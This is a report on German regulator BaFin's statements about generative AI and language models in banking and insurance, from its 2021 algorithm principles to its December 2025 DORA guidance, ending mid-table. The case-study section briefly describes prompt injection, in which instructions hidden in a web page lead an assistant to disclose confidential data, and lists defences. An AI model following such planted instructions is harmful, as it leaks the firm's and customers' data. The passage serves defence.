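# BaFin's statements on generative AI and large language models in the financial sector

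## BaFin's rules for algorithms and its first warnings about generative AI, 2021 to early 2024

The Federal Financial Supervisory Authority (Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht, or BaFin) supervises Germany's banks, insurers and securities markets. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, BaFin has commented on generative AI, which produces new text, images, code or other content in response to a request. Most of its comments concern large language models (LLMs), the models behind ChatGPT and similar systems. They range from a single paragraph in an annual risk report to a long guidance document published in December 2025. BaFin already had principles for algorithms when ChatGPT appeared, and in mid-2023 it added a passage on models, including AI, to its main risk-management circular for banks. Both texts affect how banks may use chatbots, though neither deals with chatbots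 specifically.

### BaFin and the weight of its texts

BaFin's remit covers 1,224 banking groups, 356 insurers and reinsurers, 157 pension institutions and 720 securities firms, according to its annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2023*. The European Central Bank directly supervises 22 of the banking groups because of their significance. BaFin inspects firms, and if it finds serious defects in a firm's IT, it can impose a capital add-on, which requires the firm to hold more capital.

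BaFin's publications differ considerably in how binding they are. Statutes and EU regulations bind firms directly, while a circular sets out how BaFin interprets a statute. The most important circular for banks is the Minimum Requirements for Risk Management (MaRisk), which elaborates on section 25a of the German Banking Act. MaRisk is not a law and leaves banks some discretion in applying it, but BaFin checks in its inspections whether banks comply with it. Of the 153 special inspections that BaFin counted at banks and similar firms in 2023, 114 concerned section 25a and MaRisk.

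Guidance carries less weight than a binding rule. It states a supervisory expectation, meaning what BaFin wants firms to do and will examine them against. The annual report *Risks in BaFin's Focus* lists the dangers BaFin will watch in the coming year and what it plans to do about them. The report creates no duties, but it can show a bank where inspectors are likely to look. Articles by BaFin staff explain a topic as of the publication date, and BaFin attaches a notice that it will not update them. Speeches by BaFin's president, Mark Branson, only show priorities.

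### The 2021 principles for algorithms

The broadest BaFin text from before ChatGPT is *Big data and artificial intelligence*, a 16-page paper published on 15 June 2021 that sets out principles for using algorithms in decision-making. BaFin said in its announcement that the paper grew out of a 2018 study and the consultation that followed, and that it hoped to stimulate debate, including at European level.

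BaFin had difficulty defining the scope of the principles. It defined AI as the combination of big data, computing resources and machine learning, but conceded that this definition does not separate AI from ordinary statistics. It therefore tied the principles to three traits: algorithms so complex that people struggle to verify the results, models that firms recalibrate at ever shorter intervals as new data come in, and a high degree of automation, which multiplies any error. LLMs are complex, and firms often want them for automation. Frequent recalibration fits them less well, because a bank that rents a model from a provider usually gets a fixed version and does not retrain it every day.

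BaFin called the paper's principles "preliminary ideas for minimum supervisory requirements", a basis for discussion that firms could already use as guidance. Stricter rules take precedence where they exist. BaFin did not offer to approve algorithms in advance. BaFin (2020) had already rejected that idea, which consumer advocates, politicians and industry representatives had urged it to adopt. It approves algorithms in advance only in exceptional cases, such as the internal models that banks and insurers use to calculate their required capital. Otherwise it steps in where it sees a risk, and until then the firm has to judge for itself whether its system is sound.

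The principle on management responsibility is therefore the central one. Senior management is responsible for all significant business decisions, including those based on an algorithm, so it must have enough technical expertise to understand them. If an outside provider runs the application, management must also control the outsourcing. BaFin wanted firms to estimate how likely wrong algorithmic decisions are and how much damage they could do, and to document the analysis.

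For the development phase, BaFin asked for data of sufficient quality and quantity, relevant to the task and representative of the groups affected. A firm should record why it chose a model, how it trained and calibrated it, and how it validated it, meaning how it tested whether the model does its job. Someone who did not build the model should carry out or at least check the validation before the model goes into operation. The firm should repeat the validation at set intervals and whenever something important changes, such as the input data or the law. BaFin addressed explainability in the choice of model, where the firm has to weigh a gain in predictive quality against the added complexity and give reasons if it picks the complex option. BaFin also wanted results that an independent third party could reproduce.

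Some of this is hard to apply to an LLM. A bank that uses one has rarely seen the training data, so it cannot document how the data were selected. Many LLM applications also choose words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. BaFin was not considering such systems in 2021. The paper's closest example to a language model is a bank's software that searches companies' annual reports for keywords relevant to their creditworthiness. The software reads text but outputs a classification. If that classification differs significantly from the established rating, a credit analyst makes the final decision.

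The analyst's role follows from the principle that BaFin called "putting the human in the loop". Employees should take a real part in decisions, especially when the stakes are high, and not just approve whatever the algorithm produces. BaFin outlined a procedure with rising thresholds. If a result exceeds the lowest threshold, a person must approve it. If it exceeds the next, that person must also check the input data for anomalies such as outliers. If it exceeds the highest, the process stops until the firm has re-examined the model.

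Another of its examples is sanctions screening, where firms compare payments and customers with embargo lists. Two employees used to make the comparison independently, and a third stepped in if they disagreed. An algorithm now replaces one of the two. BaFin considered this acceptable because one person still checks every case without relying on the algorithm, and another person still steps in if that person and the algorithm disagree.

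BaFin and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, followed in July 2021 with a narrower consultation on machine learning in the models that banks and insurers use to measure risk. BaFin's *Maschinelles Lernen in Risikomodellen* (2021) summarizes its position in its chapter headings: existing supervisory practice remains in place, the methods make it tempting to trust data too readily, and explainability is becoming more important.

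### Models in the 2023 risk-management circular

Two years later, BaFin moved part of this from guidance into a circular. When BaFin (2023) reissued MaRisk on 29 June 2023, it included a new module on the use of models, AT 4.3.5. The module applies to models that a bank uses in the processes MaRisk governs, expressly including automated models and artificial intelligence.

The bank is responsible for its choice of model. It must justify the assumptions behind the model, assess its suitability before use and review it regularly, which requires sufficient knowledge of the design, the main parameters and the data. It must find and correct weaknesses in the data, and set rules for how staff may use the results and, where relevant, when they may override them. It must also examine the model's limits critically and check regularly how accurate, stable and consistent the results are. The module's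 last paragraph requires a bank to ensure accuracy and also "hinreichende Erklärbarkeit" (sufficient explainability), especially where AI is involved, but BaFin did not define "sufficient".

According to PwC Deutschland's commentary *7. MaRisk-Novelle* (2023), BaFin based the module on provisions that the European Banking Authority had written for lending, and extended them to all models within the scope of MaRisk. BaFin's consultation draft, as summarised by PwC Deutschland, defines a model as a method or system that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A bank could therefore argue that an LLM which only drafts text, such as customer letters or contract summaries, is not a "model", even though the module mentions AI by name. That argument is weaker if the same LLM also helps to rate borrowers, because a credit score is a quantitative estimate.

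BaFin's own account of the module also points to lending. In *When an algorithm decides on the loan*, published on 12 July 2023, two BaFin supervisors reported how German banks use algorithms to grant credit. Some banks had fully automated their instalment loans. BaFin found no full automation in building finance, and corporate loans above a certain size require a second vote and staff involvement. The banks typically used logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method that shows how strongly each characteristic counts towards the result.

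According to the paper, BaFin intentionally worded the new module to be technology-neutral. Whether a bank may use an algorithm depends on the riskiness of the loans, the quality of the predictions and data, explainability and transparency, not on the technology or the degree of automation. BaFin later took the same approach to LLMs, regulating the activity and leaving the choice of tool to the firm. This approach is convenient for a supervisor facing a new technology because the rules don't go out of date. But the evidence behind it in 2023 came from methods that a credit analyst can follow line by line.

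### BaFin on generative AI in 2023

The July article appeared more than seven months after the release of ChatGPT and does not mention it. BaFin's other texts from 2023 are similar. In the invitation to BaFinTech, the conference that BaFin and the Bundesbank held in Berlin on 19 and 20 September, Branson and the Bundesbank's Claudia Buch asked what effects advances in AI would have. BaFin and Deutsche Bundesbank's *Programm* (2023) lists a session in which two BaFin specialists and the chief data officer of an Allianz insurer discussed how supervisors examine machine learning. No session title refers to generative AI or language models.

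Joachim Wuermeling, a board member of the Deutsche Bundesbank, was more enthusiastic in his speech at the conference. He saw "incredible opportunities" in AI and unstructured data, which includes ordinary text, and warned against regulation that would stifle innovation (*Wuermeling*, 2023). According to its annual report, BaFin spent part of 2023 checking how selected insurers met supervisory requirements when they used machine learning and AI.

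The earliest detailed BaFin statement on generative AI located so far dates from January 2024.

### How a language model produces a false answer

BaFin's warning of that month rests on how LLMs produce text. In February 2023 the Flossbach von Storch Research Institute (2023), which belongs to an asset manager, described the technology behind ChatGPT as algorithms that predict the next word in a sentence by statistical methods. This description is correct but incomplete. An LLM takes the text so far, cut into short pieces, and calculates how likely each piece in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks a piece, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match a very large body of text. Developers then train the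 model further to make its answers more useful.

This procedure never requires checking the finished sentence against the facts. A sentence can be probable because it is true, or because it resembles many sentences that are true of something else. The grammar and confident tone are the same in both cases. Specialists call it a hallucination when a model convincingly presents a false statement as fact. Developers can reduce the problem, for instance by giving the model the relevant documents or running a second check on its answers, but they have not eliminated it.

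### The 2024 risk report

BaFin (2024) published *Risks in BaFin's Focus 2024* on 23 January. The report covers AI, along with open finance, quantum computing and cryptoassets, under digitalisation, which is one of three longer-term trends and not one of the seven main risks. In his statement to the press that day, *Where does BaFin see the greatest risks?*, Branson (2024) discussed cyberattacks and dependence on IT providers at length but did not mention AI.

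BaFin's *Digitalisation* (2024) devotes two paragraphs to AI. The first covers AI in general, which banks already used in lending and insurers used to generate offers to settle claims. BaFin wrote that many models reach their decisions in a way that outsiders can hardly follow, and that firms should use them only where they can avoid this opacity. It called for rigorous governance to prevent covert discrimination, misuse and copyright infringement.

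Read strictly, the demand about opacity would rule out most uses of an LLM, because nobody can fully trace why a model with billions of internal numbers chose one word over another. The demand is also stricter than the "sufficient explainability" of MaRisk, which allows for degrees of explainability. BaFin probably did not intend a ban, since its next paragraph discussed how firms might use generative AI and which safeguards matter. A softer reading is that the firm must be able to understand and check the outcome, but not necessarily each step inside the model. BaFin did not say which reading it meant, and a risk report is not a good source for a legal test.

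BaFin observed that generative AI was developing remarkably fast. It warned that because these applications work with probabilities, they may produce false statements that are hard to recognise, or present incorrect information as fact. It saw two resulting risks for firms, liability and reputational damage, and considered both most acute where a firm uses generative AI without additional filters or human controls.

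An invented example, not one of BaFin's, shows how a chatbot's wrong answer can create a liability risk. A customer asks the chatbot on her home insurer's website whether her policy covers water that backs up from the sewer after heavy rain. Her contract excludes this unless she buys an add-on. The chatbot replies that the policy covers water damage, including backed-up drains, which is true of many other contracts but not hers. She does not buy the add-on. In the next storm her cellar floods, the repairs cost €15,000, and the insurer cites the exclusion. She has kept a copy of the chat, so she can argue that the insurer advised her wrongly and owes her the money. Whether or not a court agrees, the insurer has a dispute that a correct answer would have prevented.

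The reputational risk comes from scale. Suppose the chatbot answers 50,000 questions about cover in a year and gets one in a hundred wrong. That would leave 500 customers with a false idea of their insurance, and most would notice only when they made a claim. A newspaper would need to find only a few of them for a story. An employee who misread the exclusion might make the same mistake, but he would talk to fewer customers, and a colleague could correct him after the first complaint.

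Of the safeguards BaFin mentioned, a filter could compare the chatbot's draft answer with the customer's contract and hold the answer back if the two conflict. A human control could send every question about exclusions to an employee. The second is safer but gives up much of the saving for which the insurer bought the chatbot. It also works only if the employee checks the contract, because the wording of the false answer doesn't show that it is false. BaFin had made the same point in 2021, when it warned against people merely approving an algorithm's output.

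BaFin said that generative AI was not yet widespread in banks' standard operations, but that banks were closely examining a potentially very broad range of applications. It gave no figures, and its remark covered only banks. BaFin also referred to the forthcoming EU AI Act as a framework for responsible use.

BaFin said in the report that it would learn more about how the industry uses AI through close dialogue with firms, so that it could assess the risks, particularly those of generative AI, more precisely. It did not set firms any requirements specific to generative AI, such as a test before launch, a tolerable error rate or a duty to report failures.

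## Discrimination, dependence on a few providers and criminal misuse: BaFin's warnings from mid-2024 to late 2025

After its January 2024 warning about convincing false statements, BaFin began to write about risks that firms can't detect by checking individual answers. For example, a lender may treat women worse than men overall even if there is a plausible reason for each rejection. A bank may also lose access to a carefully tested chatbot because a provider has an outage.

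### Discrimination without a protected trait

Albers, Fahrenwaldt and colleagues (2024) distinguished bias from discrimination in the legal sense in *AI at banks and insurers*, published on 16 August in BaFin's own periodical, BaFinJournal. They defined bias as a systematic distortion of results, following the 2021 paper on algorithms. Discrimination is direct if a firm treats someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as age, sex, religion or ethnic origin, and indirect if an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a group with such a characteristic. The law allows some unequal treatment, for instance by age or income, if the firm has an objective justification.

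Albers and colleagues gave a decision based on income as an example of indirect discrimination. Suppose a lender deletes sex from its data and approves only applicants who earn above a certain amount. Women earn less than men on average, so the model rejects a larger share of them even though it has no data on sex. The lender can defend this rule reasonably well because income clearly affects whether someone can repay. A model that uses hundreds of details about each customer is harder to defend, because some of those details correlate strongly with sex or origin but only weakly with repayment. Albers and colleagues also noted that machine learning can pick up correlations with no basis in reality, and that an opaque model can hide them.

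Gaps in the training data can also lead to discrimination. If a bank trains a model on records that include no single women, the model will still score single women who apply, but without any data about them as a group.

An obvious check for discrimination is to compare approval rates between groups. This is one of many fairness metrics, which can contradict each other. In an invented example, 100 younger and 100 older people apply for a loan, and 60 of the younger and 80 of the older applicants would repay it. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve exactly those applicants and fail the test of equal approval rates. To approve 70 from each group, the lender would have to reject ten older applicants who would repay and lend to ten younger ones who would not. Albers and colleagues concluded that metrics alone cannot ensure non-discrimination. They were also wary of software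 that explains a model's decisions, because it is easy to construct cases where the model relies on a protected characteristic and the software fails to flag it.

BaFin asked firms to set up review processes that look for possible sources of discrimination, to assign clear responsibilities and to train the staff who build and use the models. In some cases a person may have to supervise the system. Where a simple model performs about as well as a complex one, firms should prefer the simple one. BaFin based these expectations on the general duty of proper business organisation in the Banking Act and the Insurance Supervision Act, and held that current law already allowed it to act against unjustified discrimination. But it did not specify a metric or a tolerable gap in approval rates, so a bank that finds a gap of five percentage points must decide for itself whether that is too much.

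Nearly all of the article is about older machine learning, but one paragraph covers generative AI. According to the article, generative AI can make unfairness worse because firms usually buy the model from a third party and know little about its training data or how it works. The article contrasts this with conventional models that clearly represent causal relationships. That overstates what conventional models do, because a logistic regression also finds correlations, though a credit analyst can at least read them.

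These remedies work poorly for LLMs. The preference for simple models gives little guidance on tasks such as drafting letters, which a logistic regression cannot do, and comparing approval rates only works for decisions to approve or reject something. A chatbot that gave shorter and less helpful answers to customers who write imperfect German might disadvantage people by ethnic origin, and loan approval data would not show it. The paper reports no case of a German bank or insurer whose model had discriminated. Its argument is based on equality law and machine-learning research, which show that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

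### Language models in the 2025 risk report

In January 2025, BaFin wrote in *Risks in BaFin's Focus 2025* that firms were increasingly using AI, especially generative AI, though many of the generative projects were still tests or pilots. LLMs typically assisted employees as internal chatbots, tools for preparing documents or coding aids for software developers. Firms made relatively little use of generative AI in contact with customers, where a false answer most easily becomes a liability. Their use of older kinds of AI was more advanced. Banks and insurers used these to detect fraud and money laundering, and insurers also used them to process some claims without an employee.

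BaFin does not say in the passage how many firms had a pilot or how many had moved beyond one.

The passage was milder on explainability than the August article, in which BaFin had asked firms to prefer simple models where the results are comparable. BaFin now said that AI models are often not explainable and are hard to verify, but it asked nothing of firms on this point. It repeated its point about bias and added that discrimination by an AI system can expose both the system's provider and the firm operating it to liability and reputational damage.

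BaFin now named two risks to financial stability that were not in the 2024 passage: dependence on a few large cloud and model providers, and herd behaviour among firms whose AI systems process information in the same way. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2024), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, had already listed dependence on third parties and market correlations among the AI-related vulnerabilities two months earlier. BaFin still classified AI under digitalisation, not as one of its six main risks. It announced that it would analyse firms' practices and plans and then communicate updated expectations.

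### Criminal use and the incident figures

When he presented the report, Branson (2025) said in *Press Conference “Risks in BaFin’s Focus”, 28 January 2025* that criminals were using generative AI to develop new methods of attack and malicious code, and to produce high-quality phishing messages quickly. He had not mentioned AI in his opening statement a year earlier. Phishing messages trick people into handing over passwords or other sensitive data. Many used to be recognisable by their clumsy wording, but an LLM can write to thousands of recipients in polite, correct German and vary the text for each one.

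The written report went a little further than the speech. In *Foreword by BaFin's President*, Branson (2025) mentioned rising numbers of state-initiated cyberattacks. In the chapter on cyber incidents, BaFin added deepfakes, which are images, audio or video manipulated with AI that attackers can use to win a victim's trust. It also pointed out that a firm's own generative AI gives attackers a new target.

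Banks had reported strong earnings for 2024, and Branson said they should use them to invest further in IT security: "This is what we expect of them." He didn't name a sum or a share of profit.

He also said that BaFin had received 258 reports of IT incidents in payment services in the first three quarters of 2024, significantly more than in previous years, and that about two in three originated at a service provider. BaFin planned more than 30 IT inspections for 2025, including follow-up inspections. None of these figures is specific to AI. The 258 reports cover any IT failure serious enough to report under the payment rules then in force, and most came from system faults, process errors and human mistakes. Only about 2.3%, or roughly six reports, concerned security incidents, a category that includes cyberattacks. BaFin did not say whether AI played a part in any of them.

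The figures neither support nor refute the claim about criminals' use of AI. BaFin suggested that firms may have fended off attacks, or that the effects may have stayed below the reporting threshold. A phishing message that empties one customer's account would probably fall below that threshold, in which case the statistics would leave out much of the crime that Branson described.

Since 17 January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has governed risks from information and communication technology at financial firms. It requires insurers and investment firms, not only payment providers, to report serious incidents. In July, Kleinknecht-Dennart and Schäfer (2025) reported in *DORA als Antwort auf steigende Cyberbedrohungen* that cyber incidents made up 7% of reports under DORA, compared with 2% under the old rules. They noted on the same slide that DORA had considerably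 widened both the definition of an incident and the group of firms that must report. BaFin had predicted in January that it would register more security incidents for this reason. The higher share therefore does not by itself show that attacks increased or that AI was behind them.

Criminals can also exploit the term AI without using the technology. In June 2025 BaFin (2025) warned consumers about a series of almost identical websites that promised automatic trading with artificial intelligence from an initial stake of €250. The operators had no authorisation, and the sites had no legal notice.

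### Dependence on a few providers

The finding that two in three reports traced back to a service provider is the closest thing BaFin had to evidence for its concentration warning, but several banks may report the same event. If a provider with ten bank customers breaks down, BaFin may receive ten reports, whereas a breakdown inside one bank produces one. The figure therefore probably overstates how often providers cause incidents, though it is a reasonable guide to how many firms are affected. In his speech, Branson spoke of two in three "incidents" rather than reports, which blurs the difference.

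*Not every concentration is a risk* (Kocatepe, 2025) gives BaFin's best account of when such dependence becomes dangerous, though it is not about AI. It argues that a large number of firms using the same provider is harmless in itself. The danger depends on whether the firms need the service for a critical or important function (DORA's term for an activity whose failure would seriously harm a firm's performance, soundness or compliance) and, if so, whether they could do the work themselves or move it elsewhere. If they could do either, a long outage would be expensive but survivable.

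A hypothetical case shows how an LLM could come to fail this test. Suppose 300 banks check payments for fraud with software from six vendors. All six products use the same LLM, which runs in one company's cloud, so the banks are less diversified than they believe. The model's developer then installs a faulty update, and the software starts to block legitimate payments. Each bank has planned for the loss of its own vendor, but the replacement vendors in the emergency plans use the same model, and the employees who used to check payments by hand have moved to other jobs. A rival developer could help, but it lacks the capacity to take on 300 new customers at once, and each bank would first have to adapt and test the software.

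The operational damage becomes a matter of financial stability when payments stop reaching people. A company waiting for money from its customers can't pay its own suppliers, and banks that never bought any AI are also left waiting for incoming transfers. If depositors take the delays as a sign that their bank is in trouble, they may withdraw their money; BaFin's report names bank runs as a possible result of serious cyber incidents. Customers could turn to another bank if only one were in difficulty, but not if most banks had the same fault at the same time.

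BaFin had data on several of these steps for IT services in general. About 2,200 supervised entities had notified it of around 24,000 material outsourcings, and one in four or five of these involved IT. More than half of the firms required to notify said they could not bring their outsourced IT services back in-house. Of those that answered, more than two thirds said moving the service to another provider was also impossible or very difficult. BaFin published no such figures for AI models.

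BaFin also cited CrowdStrike, the American security company whose faulty update crashed Windows computers worldwide in July 2024. The outage is good evidence that one supplier's mistake can disrupt airports and hospitals at the same time, but by BaFin's own account it hardly affected German finance, so it is weaker evidence about that sector.

By Kocatepe's criteria, the LLM projects in BaFin's risk report were mostly not yet a danger to the financial system. A bank that lost the chatbot its staff use to draft memos would only work more slowly for a while. In October, the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) likewise found that the use of generative AI for critical functions appeared limited, although firms were exploring new uses. The warning was therefore a forecast, which assumed that firms would move from using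 LLMs for memos to using them for payments and claims. That is a sensible assumption for a supervisor, because this kind of dependence is difficult to undo later.

Kocatepe (2025), in *Supervisory focus*, described a "twofold" concentration, on a few providers and on a few countries outside the EU, above all the United States. Large firms often buy the same service from several suppliers, which protects them if one fails, but not if sanctions or a trade dispute affect every supplier in the same country. Small firms may not be able to afford to monitor and integrate additional suppliers.

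### Herd behaviour in markets

BaFin argued that if many market participants process information with the same AI and follow the same automated trading strategies, very many of them will act alike. This herd behaviour can occur even when the AI works as its makers intended.

Markets depend on investors disagreeing. When a central bank publishes an unexpected statement, some fund managers read it as bad news and sell bonds, while others think the first group is overreacting and buy. The price moves somewhat and settles. Now suppose that most funds use the same LLM to summarise and score the statement, and it scores the statement as bad news. The funds sell within seconds of each other, few buyers are left, and the price drops further than the news warrants. Automated strategies then react to the drop, and investors who borrowed to buy their bonds have to sell to repay their lenders. An insurer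 that uses no AI still has to value its bonds at the new price. Following the model may have been reasonable for each fund, but it causes harm when they all do it together.

BaFin's report describes a real episode of this kind, though BaFin did not connect it with AI. Investors had borrowed yen at interest rates close to zero and put the money into assets with higher returns. In August 2024, a small rate rise by the Bank of Japan coincided with weak American labour data. Investors rushed to close out their yen loans, which pushed up the yen and sent the prices of the other assets sharply down. Markets soon recovered most of the losses. The episode shows that a crowded trade can unravel fast on modest news even when investors don't share a language model, so any risk from AI would add to one that already exists.

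Nobody knew how large that addition might be. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025, received 28 responses, and found that few authorities collected any data on AI-related market correlations. The effect may be smaller than it first appears, because two funds using the same model may ask it different questions and have different investment limits. BaFin offered no estimate. Its claim that AI in trading raises the risk of one-way market movements rests on reasoning about a mechanism, whereas its concentration warning was supported by outsourcing data.

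### BaFin promotes innovation and builds its own assistant

Branson's tone was friendlier when he spoke at BaFinTech in Berlin in July 2025. "We want digital innovation", he said, calling it the foundation of a competitive financial sector. According to BaFin's *We want to enable digital progress* (2025), he added that innovation was a firm part of the authority's strategic objectives for 2026 to 2029. He still listed AI's potential to worsen unfair discrimination among the risks, and said the risks of new technologies could in the worst case affect the entire financial system. According to the Bundesbank's *BaFinTech 2025* (2025), Michael Theurer of the Bundesbank, who appeared on stage with him, said that turning away from new technology would also be a risk. Neither account mentions a new requirement for firms that use AI.

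By then BaFin's staff had been using their own AI assistant, RAGulator, for three months. The name is probably a play on retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which software looks up relevant documents and passes them to a language model along with the question. In an interview that BaFin (2025) published on 7 August, Silke Deppmeyer, who heads its internal administration, said RAGulator can search, compare and summarise the many thousands of documents BaFin receives every day, such as prospectuses and audit reports. It also drafts, corrects and translates texts. Deppmeyer hoped that BaFin could later use the underlying platform to find signs of price manipulation and money laundering, but said it would not replace human expertise.

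BaFin runs the platform entirely in its own data centres and uses no public cloud. Deppmeyer explained that supervisors handle highly sensitive data and that BaFin did not want outside providers to train their AI on it. The arrangement also removes some of the dependence that BaFin was warning firms about, because an outage at an American cloud company would not take RAGulator offline. It is unclear how independent BaFin is, since Deppmeyer did not name the language model behind RAGulator. If an outside developer made the model, BaFin would still rely on that developer for better versions. Deppmeyer also gave no error rates.

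BaFin's IT divisions built the platform with help from external experts. Few small banks could do the same, and a savings bank with a handful of IT staff will normally have to rent one.

### Ties between AI companies

Nikolas Speer, BaFin's head of banking supervision, returned to the subject of AI providers on 4 December 2025. The title of his *Keynote zur „IT-Aufsicht im Finanzsektor“* (2025) indicates that he was speaking at a virtual BaFin event on the first year of DORA. Bloomberg reported the speech the same day in *German watchdog warns banks of AI industry concentration risks* (Comfort, 2025).

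Speer was more concerned about the links between AI companies than about their small number. He saw "an increasing clustering" of model operators, cloud providers, chipmakers and data centres through shareholdings, purchases of computing power and other contracts. Some of these links are vertical, such as those between a chipmaker and the model developer that buys its chips, and others are horizontal, between companies in the same line of business. He said the links are not very transparent to outsiders.

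This undermines the advice that banks should spread their risks. A bank may buy an LLM from developer A and keep developer B in reserve without knowing that both rent computing power from the same cloud company, or that A's largest shareholder is also B's main supplier. If the company they both depend on has technical or financial trouble, both LLMs may fail together. Speer expected a concentration risk "in the medium term" and told banks they would face at least the same challenges they already had with cloud services.

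Comfort's report contains no BaFin data on how many German banks depend on such linked providers. The FSB had described the same development two months earlier, pointing to global technology companies that offer both AI models and the infrastructure to train and run them. In June 2026 the Bankenverband (2026), the association of Germany's private banks, summarised a webinar at which Speer had spoken and also noted that newer models could deepen dependence on individual providers outside the EU.

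In the December speech, Speer advised banks to implement DORA. He conceded that this may at times have been "cumbersome" for them, but said it would make their operations more resilient.

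## The December 2025 guidance: applying existing technology rules to language models

Two weeks after Speer advised banks to implement DORA, BaFin explained how DORA applies to AI. BaFin's *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), dated 18 December, is a 38-page guidance document with a case study of an LLM assistant. It is mainly for banks and insurers that must follow DORA's full rules on information and communication technology (ICT) risk. It does not cover firms under DORA's simplified framework.

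### Why DORA already covers AI

BaFin started from the EU AI Act, which defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after it goes into use, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. It then focused on the term "machine-based". A machine consists of hardware and software, which DORA already regulates as "network and information systems". An AI system is therefore one kind of network and information system, and the mathematical model inside it is software. This means a bank has to protect, test and monitor a language model under the same rules as its payment software.

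This reasoning is convincing for outages and security, since an LLM runs on servers that can fail, and attackers can break into it or steal data through it. But BaFin expressly set aside the rest of the definition, including autonomy and adaptability, along with the model's mathematical method, its data and its validation. LLMs differ most from payment software in these respects.

DORA's duties also depend on the risk. BaFin wrote that AI used in a critical or important function needs more extensive safeguards than a self-service assistant that people fully supervise and that plays no part in decisions.

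### The duties over a system's life

Under DORA, the management body has final responsibility for ICT risk and must know enough to assess it. The firm must also assign responsibilities, such as responsibility for using AI-generated results in decisions. BaFin observed that firms often draw up an AI strategy and have management approve it, but cited no DORA article that requires such a strategy.

The firm must then inventory and classify its AI components, which include training data, models, software libraries and hardware. The inventory should show where the training data came from, where the firm stores it and who is responsible for it. A firm can do this for a model it trained itself, but a bank that rents an LLM usually can't trace the original training data. BaFin did not say what the bank should record instead.

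BaFin applied the same software development rules to code written by people and by machines. AI assistants now allow a lending or claims department to build complex applications without the IT department, but DORA makes no exception for such applications, so they need the same tests and documentation as any others. Every change to an AI system typically requires an independent review, documented tests and a fallback procedure. Open-source components need extra care because they may contain malicious code or their developers may stop maintaining them.

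Once AI systems are in operation, firms have to include them in their continuity planning according to the systems' importance, and test the plans at least once a year. BaFin also advised firms to monitor AI systems continuously and, where the risk justifies it, to log the systems' decisions and model versions. For systems that support critical or important functions, it suggested setting thresholds that would indicate a malfunction.

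The duty to report serious ICT incidents can cover incidents in AI systems. BaFin recommended that firms label these incidents as AI-related in their own records. If firms also passed the label on to BaFin, it could begin to identify whether AI played a part in reported failures, which its 2024 incident figures did not show.

When a firm retires a system, it should delete the model irretrievably and deactivate outdated versions. A model that the firm trained on confidential documents may still reveal their contents after the firm stops using it.

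### Testing a model that can do almost anything

DORA requires tests to establish whether a new system is suitable for its intended purpose. This is easier to establish for software with one purpose, such as calculating interest, than for an LLM that can summarise a contract, write code and answer a complaint. BaFin described two ways of testing an LLM. One is to look inside the model at the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations of a text. The other is to look only at its answers to test questions, which a person or another model judges.

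The provider may also change the model without telling the bank. In a hypothetical example, a bank tests a rented LLM on 200 questions about its products, each with an approved answer. In March the model answers 194 correctly. After the provider updates it in May, it would answer only 181. Because the bank's own software has not changed, the update does not trigger its change procedure, and the bank discovers the decline only if it repeats the test or a customer complains. BaFin advised firms to consider changes by the provider before signing a contract, and suggested involving the manufacturer in tests where appropriate. It did not say how often a bank should repeat the tests.

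Ordinary software can also become an AI system. A vendor might update a document archive that the bank approved years ago with a "summarise" button that sends text to an outside LLM. BaFin considered such connections challenging for testers to find, and they may also be present in code written by an AI assistant.

### Contracts and exit plans

BaFin had been warning about dependence on a few providers since January 2025. In the guidance, it set out what an individual firm can do about this, drawing on DORA and the cloud outsourcing notice it published with the Bundesbank in February 2024. Before signing a contract, a firm should assess the risks of the application and the suitability of the provider, including conflicts of interest and the danger of data leaking to the provider itself.

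The contract must state whether the provider may use subcontractors. If subcontractors support a critical or important function, the firm needs to know at all times who is processing its data and where. For these functions, the firm and BaFin must have the right to audit the cloud provider, and that right should extend down the chain of subcontractors. The contract must also set service levels, which for AI typically include response times and computing capacity.

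For critical or important functions, the firm also needs an exit strategy that lets it keep operating or move to another provider in good time. BaFin advised checking before signing the contract whether models, training data and configuration files can be exported, and in which formats. The firm should periodically store copies in a location independent of the provider, and it must regularly test scenarios such as a cloud outage.

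This advice suits an open-source model, which a bank can copy and run elsewhere. Developers of proprietary LLMs rarely hand over the model, so a bank that leaves can take its documents, instructions and test questions but has to adapt them to a different model. BaFin acknowledged that special cloud features, including AI services, can make a move much slower and more expensive.

Banks may also struggle to obtain the contracts that DORA requires. VÖB, the association of Germany's public banks, says in its 2026 position paper *Digitale Souveränität und Resilienz im Bankensektor* that institutions regularly lack the bargaining power to enforce audit and access rights against dominant providers. Some providers charge extra for meeting DORA's requirements. VÖB wants supervisors to examine the most critical providers centrally and share the results with banks. This would be more efficient than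 hundreds of banks demanding the same audit, though each bank would still need to check how it uses the service.

### The case study of an office assistant

The appendix describes a financial firm that plans to introduce an LLM assistant to help employees write texts, emails and presentations. BaFin covers the assistant's life cycle from data preparation to removal, and presents the safeguards as examples.

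The first danger, which can arise without an attacker, is that the assistant may process data that nobody has approved for it. The firm therefore has to classify its data by confidentiality and restrict access by role. Suppose an employee asks the assistant what the firm pays its managers, and it finds a salary file that someone left in an unprotected folder years ago. Few people would have come across the file on their own, but an assistant that searches everything can find it in response to a single question.

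BaFin advised firms to check the material they use to train a model and the documents the model consults when it answers, because attackers can try to manipulate both. Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page, and an assistant that reads the page may follow them instead of the user's request. This attack, called prompt injection, is more serious if the assistant has access to other systems, because it may then disclose confidential data from them. The suggested safeguards include isolating the LLM, limiting its access rights, monitoring for unusual activity and having a person check security-critical answers. A firm could also restrict the use of LLMs in critical or important functions.

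Another suggestion was to use tools that show employees why the model gave an answer. But such tools can miss what a model is relying on, as Albers and colleagues had warned, so a firm should not depend on them to detect an attack.

BaFin then compared three technical set-ups. Two of them involve a tenant, the separate area that a cloud provider reserves for one customer.

| Set-up | Where the data go | Main risks | Suggested safeguards |
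| --- | --- | --- | --- |
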